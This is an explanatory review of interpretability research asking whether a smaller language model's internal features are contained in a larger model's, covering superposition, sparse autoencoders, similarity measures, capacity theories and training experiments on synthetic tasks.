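# Whether smaller models' internal features are subsets of larger models' features

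## What it means for one model's features to be contained in another's

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a line in a picture curving to the left. They also look for circuits, the parts of the computation that are enough to produce the network's behaviour on some task. Most of this work uses models smaller than the ones people rely on, because small models need less computing power and are easier to analyse. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started with language models of at most two layers, when the large model GPT-3 already had 96. Some tools have since been applied to models with billions of parameters (the numbers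 adjusted during training), but there is still a gap in size between the models researchers study and the ones people rely on.

The subset claim is that a larger model contains the features of a smaller one. If it holds, a catalogue of features that took years to compile on small models also applies to larger ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concludes that if findings do not transfer, researchers should shift towards automated methods that work directly on the models of real interest. Some policy proposals already rely on such transfer. *Position* (2025) argues that leading AI companies should have to release small "analog" versions of their models, on the expectation that an intervention found in a model with 1 billion parameters will steer the same concepts in one with 70 billion.

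Calling one model's features a subset of another's has a precise meaning when there are two lists of features to compare. Much of the difficulty in making this comparison arises because networks do not come with such lists.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a list of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. In some layers, each number is the output of a neuron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers, the standard design for such models, keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can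 have tens of thousands in large ones. Its axes have no special meaning, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and the weights that read and write it without changing the model's behavior. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron a reasonable place to look for meaning.

Only some neurons respond to a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at a particular angle, and another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper proposed that features are, more generally, directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

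A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, giving each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out this interference. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this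 way is called superposition. In large language models it is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, though a widely held one.

To pull overlapping features apart, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $h$, its encoder computes a strength for each entry $i$ of a large dictionary:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big)$$

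Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, so that each input uses only a few dictionary entries. Each entry is called a dictionary feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries to the same layer of 512 neurons. A single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in the smallest dictionary became three in a larger one, although the model had not changed. The number of features an SAE finds in a model therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

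### From universality to the subset claim

The subset claim grew out of the universality hypothesis, the idea that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces research on the subject to an early study by Li and colleagues, who retrained the same network and found many neurons that correlated highly with neurons in the first version. Olah and colleagues later proposed the universality hypothesis along with two other claims, that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves and for borders between coarse and fine patterns appeared in four different image models. They also saw that correlation could mislead, since a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many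 of the same pictures despite being different features.

They thought the kind of research worth doing depended on how far the hypothesis held. If it held in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Chughtai and colleagues later distinguished two forms of universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while weak universality is the claim that models share common principles but implement them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The small networks they trained on group theory problems consistently used one algorithm but differed in the components they used to implement it, which favours the weak form. Barez and colleagues, who define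 the strong form slightly differently, as shared representations, and the weak form as shared algorithms, also find the weak form better supported. They note that the case for the strong form usually rests on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

Neither form refers to model size. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ask, among other questions, whether larger models contain the features and circuits of smaller ones and, if so, what the larger models build on them, but their experiments address the effect of architecture. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also lists the effect of model size on universality as an open challenge. Universality is symmetric, so if it held fully across sizes, the larger model would have no features of its own. The subset claim requires only that the larger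 model have all of the smaller model's features, and it allows the larger model to have any number of others.

In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues consider defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and they suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones. This definition makes the subset claim true automatically, because anything in a small model that doesn't appear in a large enough model doesn't count as a feature. They admit that the definition is "slightly circular" and do not insist on it. The subset claim can be shown to be false only if a feature in the small model can be identified without consulting the large one.

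### Four readings

For an input $x$, $s(x)$ denotes the small model's activations and $l(x)$ denotes the large model's. "Contained" could mean at least four things.

Under the concept reading, the large model must represent two inputs differently whenever the small model does. Formally, if $s(x) \neq s(y)$ then $l(x) \neq l(y)$, which means that some function, however complicated, computes $s$ from $l$. A large model that gives every input its own activation vector meets this condition regardless of what it has learned, so in practice researchers limit the function, for instance to what a simple classifier can read off. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds this limit into its measure of similarity, which depends on what a chosen family of predictors can extract from one representation about the other, so a different family can give a different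 answer.

The linear reading requires the small model's features to be a linear function of the large model's features plus a constant, $s(x) = A\,l(x) + b$. Suppose the small model has a direction for "exactly one of P and Q is true", while the large model has just two directions, one for P and one for Q. P and Q determine whether exactly one is true, so the concept reading holds. But any linear function of P and Q plus a constant has the same total over the cases "neither" and "both" as over "only P" and "only Q". The small model's feature is 0 in each of the first two cases and 1 in each of the last two, so its totals are 0 and 2, and the linear reading fails.

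Under the unit reading, each neuron or dictionary feature of the small model must have its own counterpart in the large one, a single unit that fires on the same inputs in proportion. A rotation is enough to break this correspondence. If the small model has neurons $a$ and $b$ (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and the large model has $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, simple arithmetic recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, but neither of the large model's neurons correlates with $a$ at more than 0.71.

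A feature that is contained under the unit reading is also contained under the linear one if the units are neurons, but not necessarily if they are dictionary features. Suppose the large model stores P and an unrelated feature R in opposite directions on one axis, and the two never occur together. An SAE can find both because its encoder has a ReLU, so P has a perfect counterpart. But a linear map gives a negative value for P whenever R is active. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows more generally, both analytically and in experiments, that superposition lowers linear alignment scores on raw activations even when the underlying features agree. It also offers this as a possible reason why alignment rises with model size, since larger models may compress their features less.

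Under the circuit reading, the large model must also use the counterparts in the same way. Showing that two features fire at the same times does not establish this. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds and found a pair of features whose activations correlated at 0.98 while their effects on the next token correlated negatively. Both features fire on an abbreviated journal name in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. The negative correlation comes from small effects on tokens that were probably implausible anyway, so the two models may well use the feature identically for plausible tokens, although the activation correlation alone could not show that.

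Addition modulo 113, one of the tasks that Chughtai and colleagues analyse, shows how the readings can give different results. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, for a few whole-number frequencies $k$, and adds numbers by combining angles. Suppose one network used only $k=3$ and another only $k=8$. Each circle gives the 113 numbers 113 different positions, so both networks make the same distinctions. But sines and cosines of different frequencies are exactly uncorrelated over the 113 numbers, so the best linear map from one circle to the other explains none of the variance, and no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. Both networks still use the same algorithm, so they match under a loose version of the circuit reading that requires the same steps but not the same components.

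*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) sorts notions of universality in a similar way, by whether networks share their outputs, their algorithm, the information in their representations or their individual components. The last three correspond roughly to the circuit, concept and unit readings. Networks that share outputs may still differ internally.

### Containment and similarity

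If the larger model keeps every feature of the smaller one and uses its extra capacity for new ones, as most people imagine, all four readings are true. But it may instead split a broad feature into several narrower ones, which preserves the distinctions and makes the unit reading false. It may merge several features into one, which loses the difference between them unless something else represents it. It may cover the same space with different axes. Or it may drop a feature altogether, perhaps a crude rule of thumb that it has replaced with something better, and then even the concept reading is false.

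Similarity scores are poorly suited to distinguishing containment from partial overlap. Containment has a direction, but most of these scores are symmetric, giving the same number for A against B as for B against A. In the simplest case, where all features are independent and equally strong, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score between 0 and 1, equals $c/\sqrt{mn}$ for models with $m$ and $n$ features of which they share $c$. A small model with 100 features, all of them present in a large model with 400, scores $100/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.5$. Two models with 200 features each, of which they share 100, also score 0.5, even though each lacks half of the other's features.

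One directed measure, information imbalance, takes each input's nearest neighbour in one representation and checks how near that neighbour is in the other. If neighbours in A are always neighbours in B, then A predicts B. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) showed that, on synthetic data, information imbalance detects a one-sided relationship that CKA could not reveal. According to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), an imbalance of 0 from A to B and 1 from B to A means that A completely contains B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also starts from two directed scores, but keeps only the smaller so that one-sided containment will not look like similarity. That suits its purpose, but the larger score is the relevant one for the subset claim.

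A directional measure can still miss containment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes two hypothetical systems, one with 99% of its neurons on signal A and 1% on signal B, the other with the proportions reversed. They hold the same information, but a standard score that compares distances between inputs rates them very dissimilar. Information imbalance should have the same problem, because nearest neighbours depend on the same distances. A large model could therefore contain everything in the small one and still fail the test, if what they share has little effect on the large model's distances.

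### One feature split k ways

Matching units one by one also has a direction, since one can start from each small-model feature and search the large model for its best partner. Gurnee and colleagues do this for neurons, and Wang and colleagues for dictionary features, between models of similar size. Both use the Pearson correlation between two units' activations over a large body of text:

$$\rho = \frac{E[fg] - E[f]\,E[g]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_g}$$

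In an example of a perfectly clean split, a small-model feature $f$ has strength 1 on $k$ kinds of token and 0 on everything else. The kinds never overlap, and each makes up a fraction $p$ of the text. The large model has one feature for each kind, $g_1$ to $g_k$. Nothing is lost, because $f = g_1 + \dots + g_k$.

Match $f$ with any single $g_i$. The two are active together exactly on kind $i$, so $E[f g_i] = p$. Their means are $kp$ and $p$, which makes the covariance $p - kp^2 = p(1-kp)$. Their variances are $kp(1-kp)$ and $p(1-p)$. Hence

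$$\rho = \frac{p(1-kp)}{\sqrt{kp(1-kp)\,p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{1-p}}$$

When the tokens are rare the second factor is close to 1, and the best match comes out at about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

| Kinds (k) | Best match | Verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 | Verdict at a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | present | present |
| 2 | 0.71 | present | present, barely |
| 3 | 0.58 | present | missing |
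| 4 | 0.50 | missing, barely | missing |
| 10 | 0.32 | missing | missing |

The second factor determines the result in borderline cases. It keeps the value for a four-way split just under 0.5, and it lowers the value for a two-way split below 0.7 once each kind makes up about 2% of the text.

The mathematics does not determine the cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues write that there is "no principled threshold" and use 0.5, after subtracting the best correlation that a random mixture of the other model's neurons achieves. Even a two-way split then fails whenever the subtracted baseline is above 0.21. Wang and colleagues report the share of features above 0.7, which would exclude any even split into three or more. Bricken and colleagues found a median best match of 0.72 between their two one-layer models, almost exactly the correlation between a feature and one half of itself. They suggest that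 the low matches could come from different splittings or from features that really do differ, but the correlation alone cannot distinguish the two.

If the search starts from the large model instead, $f$ is the best match for all $k$ narrow features. A split would therefore appear as a many-to-one pairing, and some pipelines discard these. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out of its main results. The paper tests whether two models' dictionary features have the same overall arrangement up to rotation, even if individual features differ, and one-to-one pairs suit that test.

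Cut-offs can also be too lenient. If the kinds are unequal, the same calculation for rare tokens gives a match of $\sqrt{q}$ between $f$ and the feature for a kind that accounts for a share $q$ of $f$'s activity. A kind with 90% of the activity gives a match of 0.95, so $f$ would pass every cut-off in the table even if the large model had no representation of the remaining 10%. If $f$ is instead predicted from all of the large model's features in a single regression, the correlation rises to 1 for a clean split, however many pieces there are, but stays at 0.95 if the remaining 10% is missing.

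## What theories of limited capacity predict

A small network lacks the capacity to represent every feature that would help with its task, so training leaves some out. Several theories hold that it leaves out the least useful ones. If the order of usefulness is the same for networks of every size, and a larger network only adds features further down that order, then the small network's features are a subset of the larger network's. The theories disagree about whether extra capacity can also change the features the smaller network already had.

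### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to reconcile two observations about language models. As the models grow, their average loss (the prediction error that training minimises) falls smoothly along a power law, yet some individual abilities appear suddenly at a particular size. Their explanation starts from three hypotheses:

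- What a model has to learn consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered sequence. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn them in order of usefulness.
- The frequencies at which text calls for the quanta follow a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for the $k$-th quantum.

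Suppose that each token depends on at most one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on such tokens from $b$ to $a$. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum, or discrete skill, takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them, and the avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Each skill appears all at once, but the average over many skills looks smooth.

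Under these assumptions, a network with 100 quanta has quanta 1 to 100, and a network with 1,000 has those plus quanta 101 to 1,000. A smaller network's quanta may be a very small part of a larger network's. In the Pythia family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the fall in loss as parameter count grows. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many parameters and, on this theory, about 4,000 times as many skills.

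The theory assumes the common order without deriving it, and also needs the quanta to be of equal size. Suppose skill A takes 2 units of capacity and lowers the loss by 10, while skill B takes 3 units and lowers it by 14. The best network with 2 units has A, but the best network with 3 units has B instead. If networks can learn part of a skill, the larger network again has everything the smaller one has. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) makes this assumption when it models a language model as solving a fractional knapsack problem, in which each unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the loss most. A lowers the loss by 5 per unit and B by about 4.7, so the 3-unit network would keep all of A and add a third of B.

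Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained networks with between 10 and 500 neurons, and the larger ones solved more subtasks, adding them roughly from most to least frequent. The order was less regular when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a network learns. Two networks may therefore differ in the rarest subtasks they learn even if the theory is right.

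The evidence from real language models is weaker. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues concede that there may be no discrete units underneath, or that perhaps "scaling totally changes what networks learn". They define quanta as computational modules and conjecture that the same ones recur at every size, which would amount to the circuit reading. But their experiments show which subtasks a network solves without showing how it solves them.

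Containment can also hold when skills are learned by degrees. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a model in which each skill has a level between 0 and 1, and skills compete for the network's parameters in proportion to their frequency and to how much of them remains to be learned. The missing part of skill $i$ is $u_i = C^{p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the skill's frequency and $C$, which is shared by all skills, starts at 1 and shrinks during training. More parameters make $C$ shrink faster, so, other things being equal, a larger network is ahead of a smaller one on every skill after the same number of steps. The model assumes that skills are independent, which is harder to defend when they outnumber the network's dimensions and have to overlap.

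### Linear networks keep the most useful features

Containment can be proved for a simpler kind of network. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies a network whose encoder, a linear map, compresses a long input vector into $N$ numbers. A separate linear decoder for each task then computes the answer from those numbers. Task $k$ comes up with frequency $\pi_k$. Its answers depend on certain directions in the input, called its features, and feature $j$ accounts for an amount $\lambda_{k,j}$ of the variance in those answers. Different tasks use directions at right angles to one another.

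With the best possible decoders, the network's loss is the variance that lies outside the $N$-dimensional space the encoder keeps, weighted by how often each task comes up. Their Theorem 3 states that the loss is lowest when the encoder keeps the $N$ features with the largest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

or frequency times variance. As an example, take a common task with frequency 0.85 and a rare one with frequency 0.15, and let the variances in both be $1/j^2$, that is 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Each extra unit of width then adds one feature:

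| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common task explained | Rare task explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common 1 | 0.8500 | 61% | 0% |
| 2 | common 2 | 0.2125 | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | rare 1 | 0.1500 | 76% | 61% |
| 4 | common 3 | 0.0944 | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | common 4 | 0.0531 | 87% | 61% |
| 6 | rare 2 | 0.0375 | 87% | 76% |

Each network contains all the features of the narrower ones. As networks get wider, the first feature of the rare task appears before the third feature of the common task, so frequency alone does not determine the order. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with 32 tasks of varying complexity, utility predicted the losses well, but frequency alone also did not predict which features came first.

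The theorem supports the linear reading but not the unit reading. If $s = U_s^\top x$ are the narrow network's activations and $l = U_l^\top x$ are the wide network's, then $s = (U_s^\top U_l)\,l$ exactly, because the wide network's space includes the narrow one's. However, the theorem determines only the space, and rotating the neurons within it does not change the loss.

Linearity and squared error are enough to make the smaller network's feature space lie inside the larger one's, except where two utilities are exactly equal and a network could keep either feature. Orthogonal tasks ensure that each step in the list is a feature of one particular task. When features overlap or occur together, the best direction to keep can be a mixture of them. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a network with room for only one of two correlated features, $a$ and $b$, represented their combination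 $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and discarded the difference between them. A network with room for both represents them separately, so the small network's single feature splits in two. A linear map can still recover that feature by adding the two. Matching individual units may miss the split, because the combination can correlate strongly with both features. If $a$ and $b$ always occur together, on 30% of inputs and with independent strengths, it correlates at about 0.92 with each.

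The ranking also depends on the training data. Suppose the width-2 network trains on the mixture above and keeps common 1 and common 2, but the width-3 network trains on data in which the "rare" task makes up 60%. Its three largest utilities are then 0.6 (rare 1), 0.4 (common 1) and 0.15 (rare 2), so it leaves out common 2, at 0.1. Since developers often change the data between models, a feature may be missing from a larger model because of its data rather than its size.

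### Why rare features need width

Theorem 3 describes the best network of each width, which training may not find. Huang and colleagues argue that narrow networks have trouble with rare features because training on common tasks keeps overwriting those features.

The smallest example has one neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare, whose directions are at right angles. The neuron points almost exactly along the common task's direction, at a small angle $\theta$ towards the rare one. Each rare example increases $\theta$, and each common example multiplies it by about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 common examples between two rare ones, only about 13% of the angle is left when the next rare example arrives, so the network repeatedly learns a little of the rare task and forgets most of it.

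Common tasks interfere less in a wider network. They change the encoder only through the part of their answers that it does not yet explain, and Theorem 4 bounds the change by the size of that part. Once a network is wide enough for the common tasks, they change the encoder little, and the remaining width is free. By Proposition 6, a rare feature can persist exactly when its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep. In the example above, the weakest feature in a width-2 network devoted to the common task has a utility of 0.2125. Rare 1 has a utility of only 0.15, so training removes it again. At width 3, the weakest common feature is common 3, with a utility of 0.0944, so rare 1 displaces it. No narrower network had common 3, so losing it does not break containment.

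Huang and colleagues extended their runs tenfold, to a million steps, but the narrow networks still did not learn the missing tasks. They found that size gave a similar advantage on rare tasks in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They also argue more generally from the power laws that relate loss to model size and data. According to these laws, a large model trained on limited data can reach a loss that a small enough model would not reach even with unlimited data, so the large model must have learned something extra. This argument does not show whether the large model kept the small one's features, because total loss can fall while a particular feature disappears.

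### Where extra capacity rearranges features

In the linear theory, a feature's contribution does not depend on which other features the network has. If contributions do depend on one another, the best small set of features may not be a subset of the best large set.

Clustering is a simple case. Suppose a system has to represent a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as the horizontal position of an object, with a few units that each stand for a single value. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance from an input to the nearest of these values. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018) prove in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* that the best $n$ values are $(2i-1)/2n$ for $i = 1$ to $n$. The best two are therefore 1/4 and 3/4, and the best three are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Neither of the best two is among the best three, because each value has to be the average of the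 inputs nearest to it, and adding a third value changes which inputs are nearest to the other two. A system that kept 1/4 and 3/4 and added the best possible third value, 1/2, would have about 41% more error than the best set of three.

Even the concept reading fails here. The system with two units distinguishes 0.45 from 0.55 because its border is at 1/2. With three units, the borders are at 1/3 and 2/3, so both inputs fall into the middle cluster. With four units, the border at 1/2 returns and each of the two original clusters is split in half, although still no unit has the value 1/4 or 3/4. The larger system keeps all the old borders only if its number of units is a multiple of the smaller one's. Comparing just two sizes could therefore be misleading in either direction.

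Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury's theorem is about statistics, so whether neural networks behave this way has to be tested. The obvious features to test are those that divide up a continuous property, such as Olah and colleagues' detectors for curves at different angles. The example shows that a larger system can be better by every overall measure, and use its capacity as well as possible, without containing the smaller one.

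A similar rearrangement could happen to whole algorithms. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, describes training as a walk between complete algorithms, with the network using one at a time. In this framework, a larger network can express more algorithms, including those available to a smaller one, but it may learn a different one. For instance, a small network might memorise answers, while a larger one finds a rule and no longer needs the memorised answers. Gokhale's framework is much more abstract than the linear theory and does not predict which features would change.

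### Superposition keeps the features and changes the geometry

A linear network gains nothing from representing more features than it has dimensions. For their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues explain this with a loss that has two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

$W_i$ is the direction representing feature $i$, and $I_i$ is its importance. The first part falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Without a nonlinear step, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps, so the network keeps the most important features and gives each its own dimension. This is the same nesting as in Theorem 3.

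With a ReLU at the output, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time, so superposition becomes worthwhile for features that are rarely active. A feature can be absent, share its dimensions with others or have a dimension to itself. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives these outcomes from how much a little more capacity for each feature would reduce the loss. The outcome for a feature also depends on the other features. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs and left the rare feature out.

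A two-dimensional network that arranges five features as a pentagon represents the same features as a five-dimensional network that gives each its own dimension. In the pentagon, the cosine between feature directions is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs, while in the larger network it is 0 for every pair. The unit reading holds for features, since each has one counterpart in the other network, but it fails for neurons, because both neurons in the small network respond to mixtures of features. The linear reading also holds, because the small network's activations are weighted sums of the five features.

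CKA does not reflect this. If the five features are independent and equally strong, CKA is $2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.63, the same value it would have if the small network represented only two of the five features.

When the larger network also uses superposition, the linear reading can fail, as it did earlier for two features stored in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues' networks sometimes stored five features in three dimensions by putting three in a triangle and the other two at opposite ends of an axis perpendicular to it. Such a network represents all five features, but its activations for the opposite pair depend only on the difference between those two. No two features in the pentagon are exactly opposite, so no linear map from the three dimensions can reproduce the pentagon's activations exactly. With independent, equally strong features, the best linear map explains 94% of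 the variance if the opposite pair are not neighbours in the pentagon, and only 56% if they are.

How many features a larger model adds depends on the degree of superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) distinguish two regimes in a similar toy network. Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, so a wider network adds features in order of frequency, much as in the quantization model. Under strong superposition, networks of every width represent all the features, and greater width only reduces the overlap between them. Squared overlaps and the loss both shrink in inverse proportion to width, so a network four times as wide has about a quarter of the interference.

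They examined four families of open language models and found all of them in the strong superposition regime. If that holds for features in general, the subset claim is true, but the larger model has no extra features and only represents the same ones more cleanly. However, they reached strong superposition in the toy network by using an optimiser that pushes every feature's vector towards full length. The toy network also has no transformer layers and only has to store the features it is given. A language model has to compute most of its features first, and a small one may lack the layers or neurons to compute a feature it has room to store.

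## Training experiments where the features are known in advance

When researchers look for a feature in a language model and don't find it, the model may lack the feature or the search may have failed. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by designing tasks so that they know which features a solution needs, training networks of different sizes on those tasks, and looking for the features in each network.

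### Artificial tasks in the training text of language models

Huang and colleagues tested their theory of width and rare features in this way. They used OLMo, an open pipeline for training language models, to train five models with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The models differ mainly in width, from 64 residual stream dimensions in the smallest to 4,096 in the largest. All but the smallest have 16 layers.

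The researchers inserted short sequences from two artificial tasks into the ordinary training text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Every sequence consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two label tokens, depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. For example, in the sequence "address analyze pony", "pony" means "true". In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose number is the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models saw only half of them in training. To answer the rest reliably, a model has to learn something about the hidden numbers. The tasks made up between $7.8\times10^{-3}$ and $2.4\times10^{-8}$ of the training data, from about a thousand sequences per batch down to one in every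 ten batches.

The comparison task needs a feature for a token's place in the hidden order. Huang and colleagues looked for it with distributed alignment search, which tests whether a model uses a given direction in its activations. It copies the component along that direction from one input to another and checks whether the answer changes as it would if the token's place had changed. In a model that had learned the task, a single direction in the first layer's residual stream passed this test 96% of the time. To compare models, the researchers used a simpler method, measuring how well a linear regression could predict the order from the 50 directions in which the activations vary most.

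Modular addition needs positions on circles, one for each frequency, as in the networks that add modulo 113. For each layer, Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all inputs with the same answer, then computed how much of the variation among the 100 averages followed each frequency. They counted a frequency as present if its share was more than twice the roughly 2% that an even split would give, and added up the counts over all layers.

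Given the same amount of task data, larger models represented both kinds of feature better and learned them faster. Models with more of these features also did better on unseen pairs. In the modular addition task, only the larger models that saw the task often enough learned to solve unseen pairs.

The runs also support the explanation that ordinary text interferes less with rare tasks in larger models. After each batch, training moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient. Huang and colleagues inserted 100 comparison sequences every 100 batches. In the first-layer neurons that the task affected most, they measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient for the task, where 0 means that training on the text does not affect the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.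 When batches included task sequences, the cosine for the whole batch in the larger model was only 0.08 ± 0.02, about as large as the accidental overlap from ordinary text in the smaller model.

Geometry explains some of this difference. Random vectors with fewer entries have larger cosines, and the residual stream has 192 dimensions in the smaller of these models and 2,048 in the larger. If the same number of neurons is compared in each, chance alone would spread the cosines about 3.3 times as widely in the smaller model. The measured spread is 4.5 times as wide. This fits the theory, in which width itself reduces interference.

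These experiments show that larger models add rare features, but they do not test whether the common features that small models already have keep their form. The task dictates the order of the tokens, so that feature can hardly change form. Frequencies could change, but Huang and colleagues counted them without checking which ones they were. Going from a small model with frequencies 3, 8 and 21 to a large model with 5, 11, 17 and 30 would count as growth, although the two models have no frequency in common. The count also rises if one frequency appears in many layers, and the smallest model has only eight layers.

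### What changes when the same network is trained again

Experiments on much smaller networks show how much the choice of features depends on chance. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects and give the result of doing one after the other. According to their analysis, the networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. A consistent way of assigning these matrices is called a representation. This task has six basic representations, not counting a trivial one, with matrices of between one and six dimensions.

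In 50 runs that differed only in the random seed, the networks most often learned two representations, usually the one-dimensional "sign" representation (which records only whether a permutation is even or odd) and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Some learned other representations, or more than two. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first and never learned the six-dimensional one. A second four-dimensional representation would have performed better than the standard one for weights of the same overall size, but the networks learned it less often, so usefulness did not fully determine which representations they learned.

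Researchers even dispute whether all these networks use one algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that Stander and colleagues found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions. For modular addition, Zhong and colleagues had found two ways of combining the circles, sometimes in the same network. The "clock" adds angles, and the "pizza" averages positions. McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these are versions of one scheme, in which each neuron responds to answers that lie close together on its circle, and several circles together identify the right answer. So whether networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes it.

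McCracken and colleagues also found a case in which a larger network has fewer features. A network with one hidden layer, and a separate input for each number, uses all of the roughly 30 frequencies available for the moduli they tested (59 to 66). Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable embedding that gives each number a learned vector, greatly reduces the number of frequencies. Earlier studies of networks with embeddings had found only three to seven. If the frequencies are the features, the deeper network lacks most of the shallower network's features, and the unit reading fails. The concept reading still holds for a prime modulus such as 59, as it did for 113. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the change happens. Chughtai and colleagues similarly found that their transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks with fewer parameters.

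Width has a different effect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. Their analysis shows that frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the dominant frequencies are spread evenly over the neurons.

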